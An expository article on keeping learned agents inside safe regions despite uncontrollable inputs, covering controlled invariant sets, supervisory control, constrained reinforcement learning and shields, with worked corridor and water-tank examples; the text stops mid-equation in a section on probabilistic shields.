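# Keeping learned agents inside a safe region when some inputs cannot be controlled

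## Safe regions, targets and inputs the agent does not choose

A learned agent is a program that picks actions by a rule, called its policy, which it acquired from data or from trial and error. Such agents steer drones, keep cars at a distance from the car in front and operate software on a user's behalf. Many of them learn by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, collects a numerical reward and adjusts its policy to collect more. This training tends to produce behaviour that is good on average, but it does not guarantee what the agent will do in a situation it has never met. The agent also cannot control everything that affects the outcome, such as wind pushing the drone or the driver ahead braking without warning.

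Engineers faced the problem of uncontrolled inputs long before they used neural networks as controllers. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, had in mind chemical processes that must stay clear of a critical region and spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere. They calculated in advance the region from which a controller can always respect the limits, then allowed only actions that keep the system there. The same calculation can protect a system with an untrusted controller. A separate component, the safety filter, checks each action that the agent proposes and passes, blocks or replaces it. Nobody needs to understand how the agent works, provided that the filter has a sound model of the environment, meaning everything the agent acts on.

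### The vocabulary

The state of an environment, x, is the information needed at a given moment to work out what can happen next. For a car on a straight road, this might be its position and speed. Two inputs change the state at each step. The agent or its filter can choose or refuse the controllable input u, which comes from a set U(x) of available actions. The uncontrollable input w, which neither can choose or refuse, may take any value in a set W(x, u). The next state is a function of all three, f(x, u, w).

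Cassez, Larsen and colleagues, in *An Introduction to Automatic Synthesis of Discrete and Timed Controllers*, illustrate the difference between controllable and uncontrollable inputs with a juggler who keeps two plates spinning on sticks. He chooses which plate to spin, one at a time, but cannot control when a mosquito lands on a plate and slows it down. He plans as though the mosquito were trying to make the plates fall, because a plan that works against a malicious mosquito also works against a random one. The plan still needs some limit on the mosquito, so the example assumes that it stays away for a fixed time after each landing. The set W(x, u) expresses such limits, and every guarantee below applies only while the uncontrolled inputs stay within that set.

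The designer specifies a failure set F of states that the system must never enter and a target set T of states that it should eventually reach. The requirement to do both is called reach-avoid.

Checking only the next state is not enough to keep an agent out of F, because the agent may reach a state outside F from which it can no longer avoid F. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that approaches an obstacle too fast for its brakes. Before the car hits the obstacle, there is already no action that can prevent the collision, and the mistake was made several steps earlier. A filter therefore needs the safe set S, which contains the states from which the agent can avoid F forever, whatever uncontrollable inputs the model allows. This set is called the maximal controlled invariant set in control theory,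 the viability kernel in viability theory and the winning region in game theory. All states outside S form the losing set.

### One step, and a corridor

The calculation of S rests on a question about a single step. Given some set of states Z, from where can the agent make sure that the next state lies in Z? The answer is the controllable predecessor of Z:

CPre(Z) = { x : there is a u ∈ U(x) such that f(x, u, w) ∈ Z for every w ∈ W(x, u) }

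A single action has to work for every value of w, including rare ones.

Take a corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, in which cell 6 is failure. The agent moves by −1, 0 or +1 and cannot go below 0. On steps that begin in cell 4 or cell 5, wind then adds 0 or 2 to its position. Anything past cell 6 counts as cell 6. Cells 0 to 3 have no wind, so only the upper end of the corridor needs spelling out:

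| Starting cell | Next cell after −1 | Next cell after 0 | Next cell after +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 or 5 | 4 or 6 | 5 or 6 |
| 5 | 4 or 6 | 5 or 6 | 6 |

Let Z be the six cells that are not failure cells. Cell 4 is in CPre(Z) because stepping back from it leads to cell 3 or 5, and neither is a failure cell. Cell 5 is not in CPre(Z) because every move from it can end in cell 6, which is a failure cell.

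### Removing states to find the safe set

To get from one step to forever, start with all the states outside F and keep deleting those from which the agent cannot be sure of remaining:

Z₀ = all states outside F

Zₖ₊₁ = Zₖ ∩ CPre(Zₖ)

The set Zₖ holds the states from which the agent can stay out of failure for at least k steps. In the corridor, Z₀ is {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. The first round deletes cell 5. The second deletes cell 4, because its only acceptable move was the step back, which could land the agent in cell 3 or cell 5. Cell 3 remains after the third round because the agent can stand still there or step back. That round deletes nothing, so the safe set is {0, 1, 2, 3}.

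In cell 3 the filter must forbid the move +1, even though it leads to cell 4, where the agent can still avoid failure on the following step. A filter that checked only whether the next state was a failure would allow this move, and two gusts later the system could be in cell 6.

The agent cannot guarantee safety from a deleted state, because for every action there, some value of w leads to failure or to a state deleted earlier. Each remaining state has an action that keeps the system among the remaining states for every w, so the agent can stay safe indefinitely by choosing such an action at each step. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) points out that the union of two sets in which the agent can remain is another such set, so the union of all of them is the only largest one.

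If there is a finite number of states, the deletions stop after at most as many rounds as there are states. A careful program needs to follow each transition backwards only once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. Cassez and colleagues note that the agent can stay safe or reach a target by choosing each action from the current state alone, without memory of earlier states.

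*Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control* (Bertsekas, 1972) showed that when the state space is infinite, the sets Zₖ can shrink towards something larger than the true safe set. Suppose that in some starting state the agent must name a whole number, after which a counter runs down from that number to failure at 0. The agent can survive any given k steps by naming a number larger than k, so no round of removal deletes the starting state. Yet the agent cannot survive forever. Bertsekas ruled out this behaviour with a compactness condition, which holds, for instance, when there are finitely many states and actions, or when a continuous system has closed and bounded sets of states, actions and disturbances. Kresse and colleagues recall that for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, no algorithm computes the losing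 set exactly in every case.

### Adding states to reach a target

For the target the procedure runs the other way. Start with T and keep adding states from which the agent can force the system into what is already there:

A₀ = the target states outside F

Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ ∪ (CPre(Aₖ) with the states of F left out)

Now Aₖ is the set of states from which the agent can force a visit to the target within k steps. Let cell 0 be the target. The first round adds cell 1, the second adds cell 2, the third adds cell 3, and later rounds add nothing. Cell 4 is left out because stepping back from it may lead to cell 5, which no round has added. So the agent can force a visit to cell 0 from every cell of the safe set, and from cell 3 it needs three steps.

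That guarantee holds only if the agent chooses a move that takes it to a cell added in an earlier round. Avoiding forbidden moves is not enough, because standing still in cell 2 is safe and a filter that enforces only safety will let the agent stay there forever.

The target set and the safe set can differ. If cell 4 is the target, the agent can force a visit from cells 0 to 3 by walking up the corridor. But cell 4 is outside the safe set, so a system that carries on after arriving there may be blown into failure. Whether the visit still counts as success depends on the convention used. In reach-avoid tasks, Kresse and colleagues treat the goal as terminal, so the model does not follow a run after it enters the goal. This suits a drone that lands and switches off, but not a car that arrives at a junction at speed. For the car, the designer ought to place the target inside the safe set.

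Removal and addition are two ways of describing the same algorithm. Addition starting from F also finds the states from which the disturbances can force a failure, in the order cell 6, cell 5, cell 4. The remaining states form the safe set. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) states that, in games on graphs generally, a player who starts outside the opponent's attractor (the states from which the opponent can force a visit to a given set) can always stay outside it.

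### Who moves first

In the definition of CPre, the agent commits to u before w is settled, and this order can affect whether it can guarantee safety. Consider an agent on a ledge one step wide. The agent leans by −1 or +1, a gust pushes it by −1 or +1, and it falls unless the sum is 0. An agent that feels the gust before leaning can always cancel it, but one that must lean first cannot be sure of staying on the ledge, since each lean is wrong for one of the gusts. The ledge therefore satisfies "for every w there is a u" but not "there is a u that works for every w".

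Bertsekas and Rhodes worked out the consequences for a pursuer and an evader. Either side is certain to win from positions where it can win even if it must declare each move first. Between the evader's winning region and the pursuer's there is generally a third, where neither side has a guarantee, and the ledge is in it. Choosing moves by coin toss would help an agent on the ledge only a little. If the gusts do not depend on the coin, the agent survives each step with probability one half, and ten steps with probability 1 in 1,024.

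In the corridor, it makes no difference whether the filter or the wind acts first, because stepping back from cells 4 and 5 is the best reply to either wind, but this has to be checked case by case. The cautious choice is to assume that the filter acts first. This is also realistic when the filter's sensors measure the last gust but not the next one, or when a filter approves a call to a software tool, because the result arrives only afterwards. Continuous time has no separate turns, so theorists restrict what the disturbance may react to. In *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026), the disturbance player fixes a strategy that cannot anticipate the controller's future inputs, and the controller then picks its signal. Every starting state in this game falls into either the safe or the unsafe set.

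### Target tubes

The 1971 work on minimax reachability (minimax because the controller minimises the worst that disturbances can do) let the acceptable region change with time. A target tube is a sequence of regions X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ, and the state must be in Xₖ at time k. A landing aircraft has a tube of this sort, wide at first and narrow at the runway. The next state is fₖ(x, u) + gₖ(w), so the disturbance arrives as an addition to wherever the controller steered. Bertsekas and Rhodes compute backwards from Mₙ = Xₙ:

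Eₖ₊₁ = { z : z + gₖ(w) ∈ Mₖ₊₁ for every w ∈ Wₖ }

Mₖ = { x ∈ Xₖ : fₖ(x, u) ∈ Eₖ₊₁ for some u ∈ Uₖ }

The agent has to aim inside the set Eₖ₊₁, which is the next region shrunk by a margin for the disturbance. For example, if wind may add 0 or 2 to the cell number and the next cell must be at most 5, the agent has to aim at cell 3 or lower. The set Mₖ contains the states from which the agent can aim inside Eₖ₊₁. The agent can keep the system in the tube from a given starting state if and only if it can choose an action there to aim inside E₁.

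Applying this to the corridor, with {0, …, 5} as the region at every time, gives the same sets as the removal rounds: {0, …, 5} at the last time, {0, …, 4} one step earlier, and {0, …, 3} at all times before that. Strictly, the corridor needs Bertsekas's later formulation, in which the possible disturbances may depend on the state. If only the final region matters, every other Xₖ can be the whole space. The problem is then to be in a target at exactly time n, rather than to reach it eventually.

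All of this assumes that the controller knows the state. When the controller has only noisy measurements, the 1971 method for linear systems tracks an ellipsoid guaranteed to contain the state and requires the whole ellipsoid to fit in the tube. This condition is sufficient for safety but no longer necessary, so the method may reject starting states from which a better controller would succeed.

### Supervisors that can only forbid

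Factories and communication networks change through separate events, such as a machine starting a job, a packet arriving or a machine breaking down. Ramadge and Wonham (1987) built a control theory for such systems in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, and their survey *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989) sets out its central condition. A supervisor observes the events and can disable some of them, such as a machine starting a job. It cannot disable the events in the set Σᵤ of uncontrollable events, which includes breakdowns and packet losses.

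Let L be the set of event sequences that can physically occur, K the set of sequences that the designer allows, and K̄ the set of all beginnings of sequences in K, complete ones included. Then K is controllable when

K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄

The set K of allowed histories is controllable if every uncontrollable event that can physically follow an allowed history produces another allowed history. If K fails this condition, some event that nobody can prevent leads out of it, and no supervisor can enforce K as it stands. A supervisor can instead enforce the largest controllable subset of K, which exists because any union of controllable sets is controllable. Repeatedly removing the histories that violate the condition finds this subset. If an automaton with m states describes L, the set of physically possible histories, and one with n states describes K, this takes at most mn rounds. A supervisor that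 enforces the largest controllable subset is called maximally permissive because it forbids no more than it must.

Ramadge and Wonham apply the method to a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. The rooms are connected by one-way doors, each of which only one of the animals can use. The supervisor can shut every door except one of the cat's. The animals must never share a room, and it must always be possible for both to return to where they started. In the solution, the supervisor lets whichever animal leaves its home room first move through part of the maze, and keeps the other locked in its home room.

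Return must remain possible because a supervisor could otherwise satisfy the controllability condition by halting the system. Suppose the corridor is modelled as events, with the agent's moves controllable and the gusts that follow them uncontrollable, and everything that avoids cell 6 is allowed. A supervisor could then let the agent walk to cell 5 and disable all three moves, so that no gust follows. Safety games exclude this by requiring that the agent always has an action. Supervisory control excludes it with a nonblocking condition, which requires that the system can still complete a task from every allowed history. If the task is to visit cell 0, the largest controllable behaviour that meets this condition again keeps the agent in cells 0 to 3. The nonblocking condition is weaker than the requirement in the target computation that the agent can force the outcome, since completing the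 task may depend on luck with the uncontrollable events.

The number of states in a combined model grows exponentially with the number of parts, so a modest bound in m and n can still be impractical for a factory with many machines.

### Rewards, budgets and blocked actions

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* divides the field into three branches: changing the reward, adding a second cost function and blocking unsafe actions while the system runs. These differ considerably in what they guarantee, as a small example shows. An agent makes the same delivery many times. The long route earns 10 and never fails, while a shortcut earns 12 on average but fails on 5% of runs.

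Changing the reward means subtracting a penalty for failure, but with any finite penalty the agent will still take a risk if failure is unlikely enough. With a penalty of 30, the shortcut is worth 12 − 0.05 × 30 = 10.5, so the agent takes it on every run. With a penalty of 50, it is worth 9.5 and the agent avoids it. If the shortcut fails on only 1% of runs instead of 5%, it is worth 11.5 even with the higher penalty, and the agent takes it again.

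The approach with a second cost function uses a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, probabilities for the next state and a reward r. The constrained kind adds a cost c and a budget d, and asks for the policy that solves

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(xₜ, uₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(xₜ, uₜ) ] ≤ d

Here E is the average over all the runs that the policy might produce, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. For short runs, γ can be set to 1. Suppose a run that ends in failure has a cost of 1, any other run has a cost of 0, and the budget is 0.01. An agent that takes the shortcut on one run in five has an average cost of 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, which equals the budget, and earns 10.4 on average. This is the best mix of the two routes within the budget, so maximising reward leads the agent to fail as often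 as the budget allows.

The bound limits the average cost over runs, so it does not guarantee that any particular run is safe. Each run has a cost of either 0 or 1, and a cost of 1 means the system has left the safe set. If each run fails with probability 1%, the probability of at least one failure in 100 independent runs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, even though the policy meets its constraint throughout. A budget of zero would be stricter, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if the probability of failure is zero. Even then, the guarantee applies only to the policy that solves the problem, and an agent may fail many times while learning that policy.

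Blocking works on each action separately. A shield is a safety filter that lists the permitted actions in each state, and with the safe set in hand the list is easy to write down:

permitted(x) = { u ∈ U(x) : f(x, u, w) ∈ S for every w ∈ W(x, u) }

The list allows all three moves in cells 0, 1 and 2 of the corridor, but only −1 and 0 in cell 3. It is maximally permissive because it omits only actions that could lead to a state where some sequence of disturbances makes failure unavoidable. A designer can give the agent the list before it chooses, or let it choose and then replace any action that is not on the list. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes how an agent whose action is replaced during training may credit the rejected action with the reward that the substitute earned. The training procedure should therefore attach the reward to the action the system took. The designer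 may also state the failure set in temporal logic, a formal language for describing when events happen, and let software translate it into states.

A shield built for the worst case makes the agent more cautious because it ignores how likely each disturbance is. In the delivery example, it blocks the shortcut even if a dangerous gust comes only once a century, and the agent earns 10 per run, less than the budgeted agent's 10.4. If the shield leaves no permitted action, the designer has to relax the requirement, for instance by limiting the probability of failure over a fixed number of steps.

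The shield's guarantee covers every run, during and after training, that starts in the safe set and involves only disturbances included in the model. Suppose the wind in the corridor also reaches cell 3, but the model omits this. The shield lets the agent stand still in cell 3, a gust carries it to cell 5, and the next gust can cause a failure. If the model included the correct wind, removal would delete cell 3 too, and the safe set would shrink to {0, 1, 2}.

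## A water tank with an uncontrolled outflow

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates its method with a hot-water tank. A learning agent opens and closes the inflow valve, and a heater keeps the water warm. The heater's energy use depends on how full the tank is, but the designer does not know exactly how, so the agent has to try different levels to find those that use little energy.

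The tank holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and a closed one lets in nothing. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the agent must also keep each valve setting for at least three seconds.

The agent chooses only the valve setting. The outflow and the exact inflow rate are part of the uncontrollable input w. Over one second, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres if the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre if it is closed.

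The state includes how long the valve has been open as well as the water level. At 96 litres, an agent that has had the valve open for three seconds can close it in time, but one that opened it a second ago must leave it open for two more, and 4 litres may arrive before then.

### From written rules to permitted actions

In 2015, Bloem and three co-authors proposed that a component called a shield could be attached to a system to enforce safety rules while it runs. Alshiekh and colleagues later adapted the idea to agents that are still learning. The designer writes the rules and supplies an abstraction, a simplified model of the environment that keeps only the facts needed for safety. Software computes the shield from the rules and the abstraction.

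Linear temporal logic, the language of the rules, describes whole histories. G in front of a condition means that it holds at every step, and X means that it holds at the next step. The limits on the level become G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). The rule about wear needs X as well:

G( (open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed) )

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. A fourth formula imposes the same rule with "open" and "closed" exchanged.

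All four formulas are safety properties, meaning that any violation occurs within finitely many steps. "The tank will be full at some point" is not a safety property, because no finite period without a full tank disproves it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review in *Communications of the ACM*, explains that a shield can sometimes enforce such a requirement by blocking every state from which the agent could no longer fulfil it. This works only under an assumption about the agent, for instance that it occasionally tries every available action.

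A program translates the formulas into an automaton, a machine that reads the history step by step and stores just enough of it to detect a violation. For the tank, the automaton needs an error state and six others: valve closed for one second, for two, or for three or more, and the same three for an open valve. It distinguishes only levels below 1 litre, from 1 to 99 litres, and above 99 litres. It treats any level outside the middle range as an error, so the agent loses a litre of usable volume at each end.

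The abstraction divides the tank into 100 bands of one litre each and lists the possible moves between them. From the band between 50 and 51 litres, an open valve leads to the same band or one of the two above, and a closed valve leads to the same band or the one below. The abstraction leaves out the heater's energy use and the likelihood of each outflow, so they do not add to the computation. It must be conservative, which means that it includes everything the real tank can do, even if it also includes behaviour the real tank never shows.

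Software then combines the automaton and the abstraction into a game. One player sets the valve, and the opponent moves the water level within the limits of the abstraction. Pairing the six automaton states with the 100 bands gives 600 game states. Alshiekh and colleagues add one state for a broken rule and a "paradise state" for observations the abstraction rules out, for a total of 602.

The removal procedure used for the corridor finds the safe set of this game. Among levels between 1 and 99 litres it deletes only nine states:

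- The first round deletes states where the agent may not yet reopen the valve and the level is below 2 litres, and states where it may not yet close the valve and the level is 97 litres or more.
- The second round deletes the states that can lead into those. In them, the valve has been closed for one second with 2 to 3 litres in the tank, or open for one second with 95 to 97 litres.
- The third round deletes nothing.

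The shield permits every action that keeps the system in the safe set whatever the water does. Here is part of the resulting table, where a level on a boundary belongs to the higher range:

| Valve setting so far | Level in litres | Permitted next setting |
|---|---|---|
| Closed for 3 seconds or more | 1 to 2 | open |
| Closed for 3 seconds or more | 2 to 93 | open or closed |
| Closed for 3 seconds or more | 93 to 99 | closed |
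| Open for 3 seconds or more | 1 to 4 | open |
| Open for 3 seconds or more | 4 to 97 | open or closed |
| Open for 3 seconds or more | 97 to 99 | closed |
| Open for 1 second | 1 to 95 | open |
| Closed for 1 second | 3 to 99 | closed |

Alshiekh and colleagues report the thresholds 93 and 4, and the others follow from the same arithmetic. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds in which up to 6 litres may flow in, so it can safely open the valve only at 93 litres or below (99 − 6). Closing the valve commits it to three seconds in which up to 3 litres may flow out, so it can safely close the valve only at 4 litres or above (1 + 3). A filter that looked only one second ahead would let the agent open the valve at 95 litres, and when the filter later detected the danger, the rule about wear would forbid closing it.

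Between these thresholds, the agent can search for the cheapest level. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, given the abstraction, the shield blocks only the actions it must. For each blocked action, they construct an environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, but where the action creates a nonzero probability of a violation whatever the agent does afterwards. The real tank may be safer than the abstraction assumes. If its inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres a second, opening the valve at 94 litres is harmless, but the shield still forbids it.

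### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A preemptive shield gives the agent the row of the table that applies, and the agent chooses an action from it. The system executes only actions the agent picked, so it is clear which action earned the reward. However, the learning algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions. The 2025 review mentions that two common algorithms, proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning, have versions that do this, and notes that a preemptive shield can be hard to integrate with algorithms that lack such a version.

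A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and overwrites the choice only if it is unsafe. It works even with a finished policy that nobody can retrain, and the agent need not know that the shield exists. During training, though, the designer must decide what the agent should learn from a rejected proposal. Say the tank is at 95 litres with the valve closed, the agent proposes to open it, and the shield keeps it closed. The agent credits "closed" with the reward that follows. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to score "open":

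- The agent can record a penalty for it. This teaches the agent that the proposal was bad without anything having overflowed, but does not guarantee that unsafe proposals disappear from the final policy.
- The agent can record the same reward as for the action that the shield executed. "Open" and "closed" then look equally good at 95 litres, and the agent has no reason to stop proposing "open".

With either method, the shield has to stay in place after training.

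Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent rank several actions. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action and picks one of its own only if every ranked action is unsafe. The agent can then update its estimates for the rejected actions in the same step, so a ranking of three allows up to four updates.

The proof that learning still converges treats the environment and the shield together as one larger Markov decision process. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes then converges on this one too. The proof requires the agent to see the shield's state as well as the environment's. At 50 litres, for example, the shield overwrites "closed" if the agent opened the valve a second ago, but executes it if the valve has been open for three seconds. An agent that saw only the level could not tell why the same action at the same level had different effects. If the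 shield enforced only the limits on the level and no timing rule, seeing the level would be enough.

The shield must also choose its replacements by a rule that stays fixed over time, although the rule may involve chance. The argument only transfers existing convergence proofs, so adding a shield to an algorithm that has no such proof does not supply one.

### What happened in training

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on the tank and several other simulated tasks. Most of the agents used Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. For the tank, the researchers also used SARSA, a closely related method that updates its estimates from the action the agent takes next. Their shorter version of the work, published in 2018, leaves out the Atari game and adds a Pac-Man maze.

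| Task | Time to compute the shield | Without a shield | With a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | under 1 second | finds the best policy | finds it in much less time |
| 9 × 9 grid with walls and bombs | 2 seconds | incurs penalties for violations | no violations, faster learning |
| 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds | incurs penalties for violations | no violations; best path in one variant |
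| Car driving round a block | 2 seconds | still crashes at the end of training | never crashes, faster learning |
| Atari game *Seaquest* | not reported | similar score, no guarantee | similar score, no violations |
| Pac-Man maze, 18 × 5 | under 7 seconds | learns less well | clears the maze from the first episode |

The *Seaquest* agent steers a submarine and receives only the screen images. Its shield reads depth, oxygen and the number of divers aboard directly from the simulator. The shield forces the submarine to surface before the oxygen runs out and prevents it from surfacing without divers while it still has enough oxygen. The shield therefore has far better information than the agent, and a designer cannot count on having that information outside a simulator.

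On the larger grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for rejected proposals found the best path. Agents that submitted a single action or received penalties settled on worse paths. On the smaller grid, an unshielded agent that received a large penalty for unsafe actions never matched the other agents' reward.

The construction guarantees that no violations occur if the abstraction is correct, and in the grid tasks it was exact. The evidence for faster learning is weaker. Alshiekh and colleagues plot reward per episode but don't report the number of repeated runs. Part of the gain may also come from the extra updates rather than from avoiding crashes, since an agent that updates four estimates per step learns more from each step than an unshielded agent that updates one.

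A demonstration in the 2025 review avoids some of these problems. A drone delivers packages on a grid while a second drone flies nearby. In the shield's model, the second drone tries to collide with the first. The shield offers the agent safe actions in advance, so the agent has no rejected proposals to learn from, and the learning curves average five runs. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward. The shielded agent never collided and needed a fraction of the training, because the shield handled the hard part of the task, avoiding the second drone. The review also warns that shielding can slow learning. An agent may need experience of unsafe states to understand its task, and a restrictive shield may keep it from exploring the routes that lead to the best policy.

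### Agents that lean on the shield

An agent that trains behind a shield has little reason to learn what the shield already handles. The review lists this as a possible advantage because the designer can use a simpler reward. But an agent that gives "open" and "closed" the same score when the tank holds 95 litres is dangerous without the shield.

Frequent corrections are a nuisance even if the shield stays in place. For the tank, a correction means only that the valve stays as it was or switches early. For a robot, it can mean sudden braking, which strains the machine, is unpleasant for anyone nearby, and costs time while the robot gets moving again. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, looked for ways to make such interventions rare.

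The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward each time the shield intervenes. Thumm and colleagues tried this in a simulated robot task. A penalty of 0.01 did not change how often the agent triggered the shield. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent avoided the shield above all else, and its performance fell drastically. A designer would have to find a useful value between the two, if one exists, and search again for each new task.

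They propose changing the action before the emergency system needs to act. Each of their agent's actions lasts several time steps, and the shield checks the robot's path at every step. Before an action begins, their program predicts the entire movement followed by an emergency stop, and tests whether the robot could touch any place that an obstacle might occupy by then. If it could, one method draws up to a fixed number of random actions until one passes the test, and uses a neutral action if none does. The other method steers the robot towards a nearby point that it can reach without a conflict. The shield still checks every time step, so a poor replacement may cause an emergency stop but not a collision.

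Thumm and colleagues compared both methods with constrained reinforcement learning, which trains the agent to keep some quantity within a budget, in this case the number of interventions. They ran the tests on a task in which a robot works alongside a person and on the OpenAI Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks with hazards. They report that their methods, together with the shield, gave policies that performed well, had no safety violations and needed few interventions. Constrained learning alone cannot guarantee zero violations, but it can be a reasonable way to make interventions rarer once a shield has ruled out collisions.

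### Who supplies the abstraction?

The tank's shield relies on a model that someone has to provide, and it is only as good as that model's figures for inflow and outflow. In *Safety through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) object that designing and testing such a model takes users effort, and that the computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of the states and actions. They propose that the user instead specify which actions are unsafe in which states, and which actions can never be part of the best solution. The shield then blocks these actions without a model or advance computation.

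This removes the software's part of the work, but the user still has to identify the unsafe actions. Politowicz and colleagues assume that an unsafe action ends the episode at once with the lowest possible reward. In the tank, however, opening the valve at 94 litres causes no trouble until the third second. To list that action as unsafe, the user would have to work out the threshold of 93 litres by hand. That is easy for one tank with one valve, but much harder for a system in which many small decisions together cause a failure.

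Alshiekh and colleagues concede that the need for a model is the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable. If the set of safe actions depends on the state of the environment, someone must know at least approximately when an action is unsafe. The model can be coarse, and it can be finite even when the real system has infinitely many states. For the tank, a hundred bands and a few flow limits are enough, even though nobody knows how the heater behaves.

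Knowing that some model is necessary does not help a designer tell whether a particular model is right, and a small error can be serious. Suppose the outflow can reach 2 litres a second instead of 1. If the inflow is at its minimum, the level then falls even while the valve is open, so the safe set is empty and no shield exists. A shield built on the 1-litre figure would still run. After an observation that the abstraction had ruled out, such as a drop of 2 litres in one second, it would move to the paradise state and permit every action from then on. Alshiekh and colleagues count that state as a win for the agent's side because the shield has to be correct only in environments that fit the abstraction. An engineer who installs a shield would do well to connect the paradise state to an alarm and a fallback policy.

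According to the review, a shield can keep a system out of any state marked as a collision, but cannot ensure that a camera recognises the object in front of it. Current methods also handle environments with billions of states, according to the review, but real applications may need far more.

### Rules that change while the system runs

Sometimes the designer knows how the system moves but not which safety rule will apply. A robot in an unfamiliar building, for example, discovers obstacles as it goes, and each one enlarges the failure set. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. Recomputing the shield after each discovery may take too long. Preparing a shield in advance for every arrangement of obstacles is infeasible, because even the coarsest grid in the paper divides the robot's field of view into 400 cells,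 which gives 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements.

Corsi and colleagues instead prepare one shield for each cell, as though that cell held the only obstacle. When the robot sees which cells are occupied, the program keeps only the actions that the shields for those cells all permit. This can leave a state with no permitted action. In a 7-litre tank with usable levels from 1 to 6, for example, the agent could obey "never run dry" forever by leaving the valve open, and "never overflow" by leaving it closed. It cannot obey both, because opening the valve may add 6 litres before the agent can close it again, and the tank has room for at most 5. The program therefore deletes states without a permitted action, then any action that could lead to them, and repeats this until nothing changes. The result is as permissive as a shield computed from scratch on the same grid, and the program finds it faster because the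 prepared shields have already excluded most of the unsafe actions.

The robot sees only a square around itself, so the shield treats everything beyond the edge as an obstacle. As the robot moves, a new shield replaces the old one only once the robot is inside the new safe set. Preparing the shields took about 3 to 19 minutes, depending on how fine the grid was. Corsi and colleagues then ran 70 random navigation problems for each grid. Adapting the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, and was up to five times faster than recomputing it. The simulated robot moves in steps of 0.1 seconds, so a real robot at that pace would often have to wait for its shield to update.

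The robot never collided with anything, which the construction guarantees for stationary obstacles, but it sometimes got stuck. The method can be used when the designer does not yet know where the obstacles are. However, it requires correct equations of motion and disturbance limits, so it does not help if the designer has underestimated a tank's outflow.

### Several learners

If several agents learn in the same environment, each is an uncontrollable input to the others. A central shield can treat them as a single player choosing a joint action, but then the agents have to communicate at every step. Suppose the tank has two inflow valves, each with its own agent, and the level is 90 litres with both valves closed. Either agent may open its valve, since 6 litres still fit, but if both do, 12 litres may arrive, which is too much for the tank. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement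 Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) shows how to split a central shield into separate ones that need no communication. Every combination of individually permitted actions must be safe, and each agent must be able to work out the next state of its own shield without knowing what the others did. The algorithm starts from one safe joint action, such as both valves closed, then considers further actions for one agent at a time, adding an action only if every resulting combination meets both conditions. The split shields keep the central shield's safety guarantee but may forbid more actions. In the paper's tests on several tasks, agents with split shields performed about as well as agents with a central shield, and none broke a safety rule. In the tank, if both agents can see both valve settings, the agent considered first may open its valve at 90 litres, and the other must keep its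 valve closed at that level even when the first agent does not open its own. If they see only the water level, the algorithm does not let the first agent open its valve either, because the level can stay the same whether that valve is open or closed, and the second agent could not tell which state its own shield should be in.

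## Pac-Man and ghosts that move by chance

The shields for the corridor and the water tank are designed for the worst disturbance, however unlikely it is. In the arcade game Pac-Man, such a shield might block every action. The player steers Pac-Man through a maze to collect dots while ghosts try to catch him, and several ghosts that cooperated perfectly could corner him in many mazes whatever he did. The game's ghosts are less organised, and watching them for long enough makes it possible to estimate how often they turn each way at a junction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) uses such estimates to calculate how likely failure is after each action, instead of only whether it is possible.

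### The corridor with a rare gust

Suppose that in cells 4 and 5 of the corridor the gust of 2 comes with probability 0.1 on each step, independently of earlier gusts. Let p₄ and p₅ be the lowest probabilities of ever reaching cell 6 that the agent can achieve from those cells. Stepping back is the best move in both. From cell 4 it leads to cell 3, where the agent can stay safe forever, or, with a gust, to cell 5. From cell 5 it leads to cell 4 or, with a gust, to failure. This gives two equations:

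p₄ = 0.1 p₅

p₅ = 0.1 + 0.9 p₄

The solution is p₅ = 0.1/0.91, or about 11.0%, and p₄ is a tenth of that, about 1.1%. The worst-case analysis excluded both cells and did not distinguish between them.

A larger model has one equation per state. To find the least probability of failure within k steps, a program sets V₀(x) to 1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere, and then repeats, for every state outside the failure set,

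Vₖ₊₁(x) = min over u of Σ P(w | x, u) Vₖ( f(x, u, w) )

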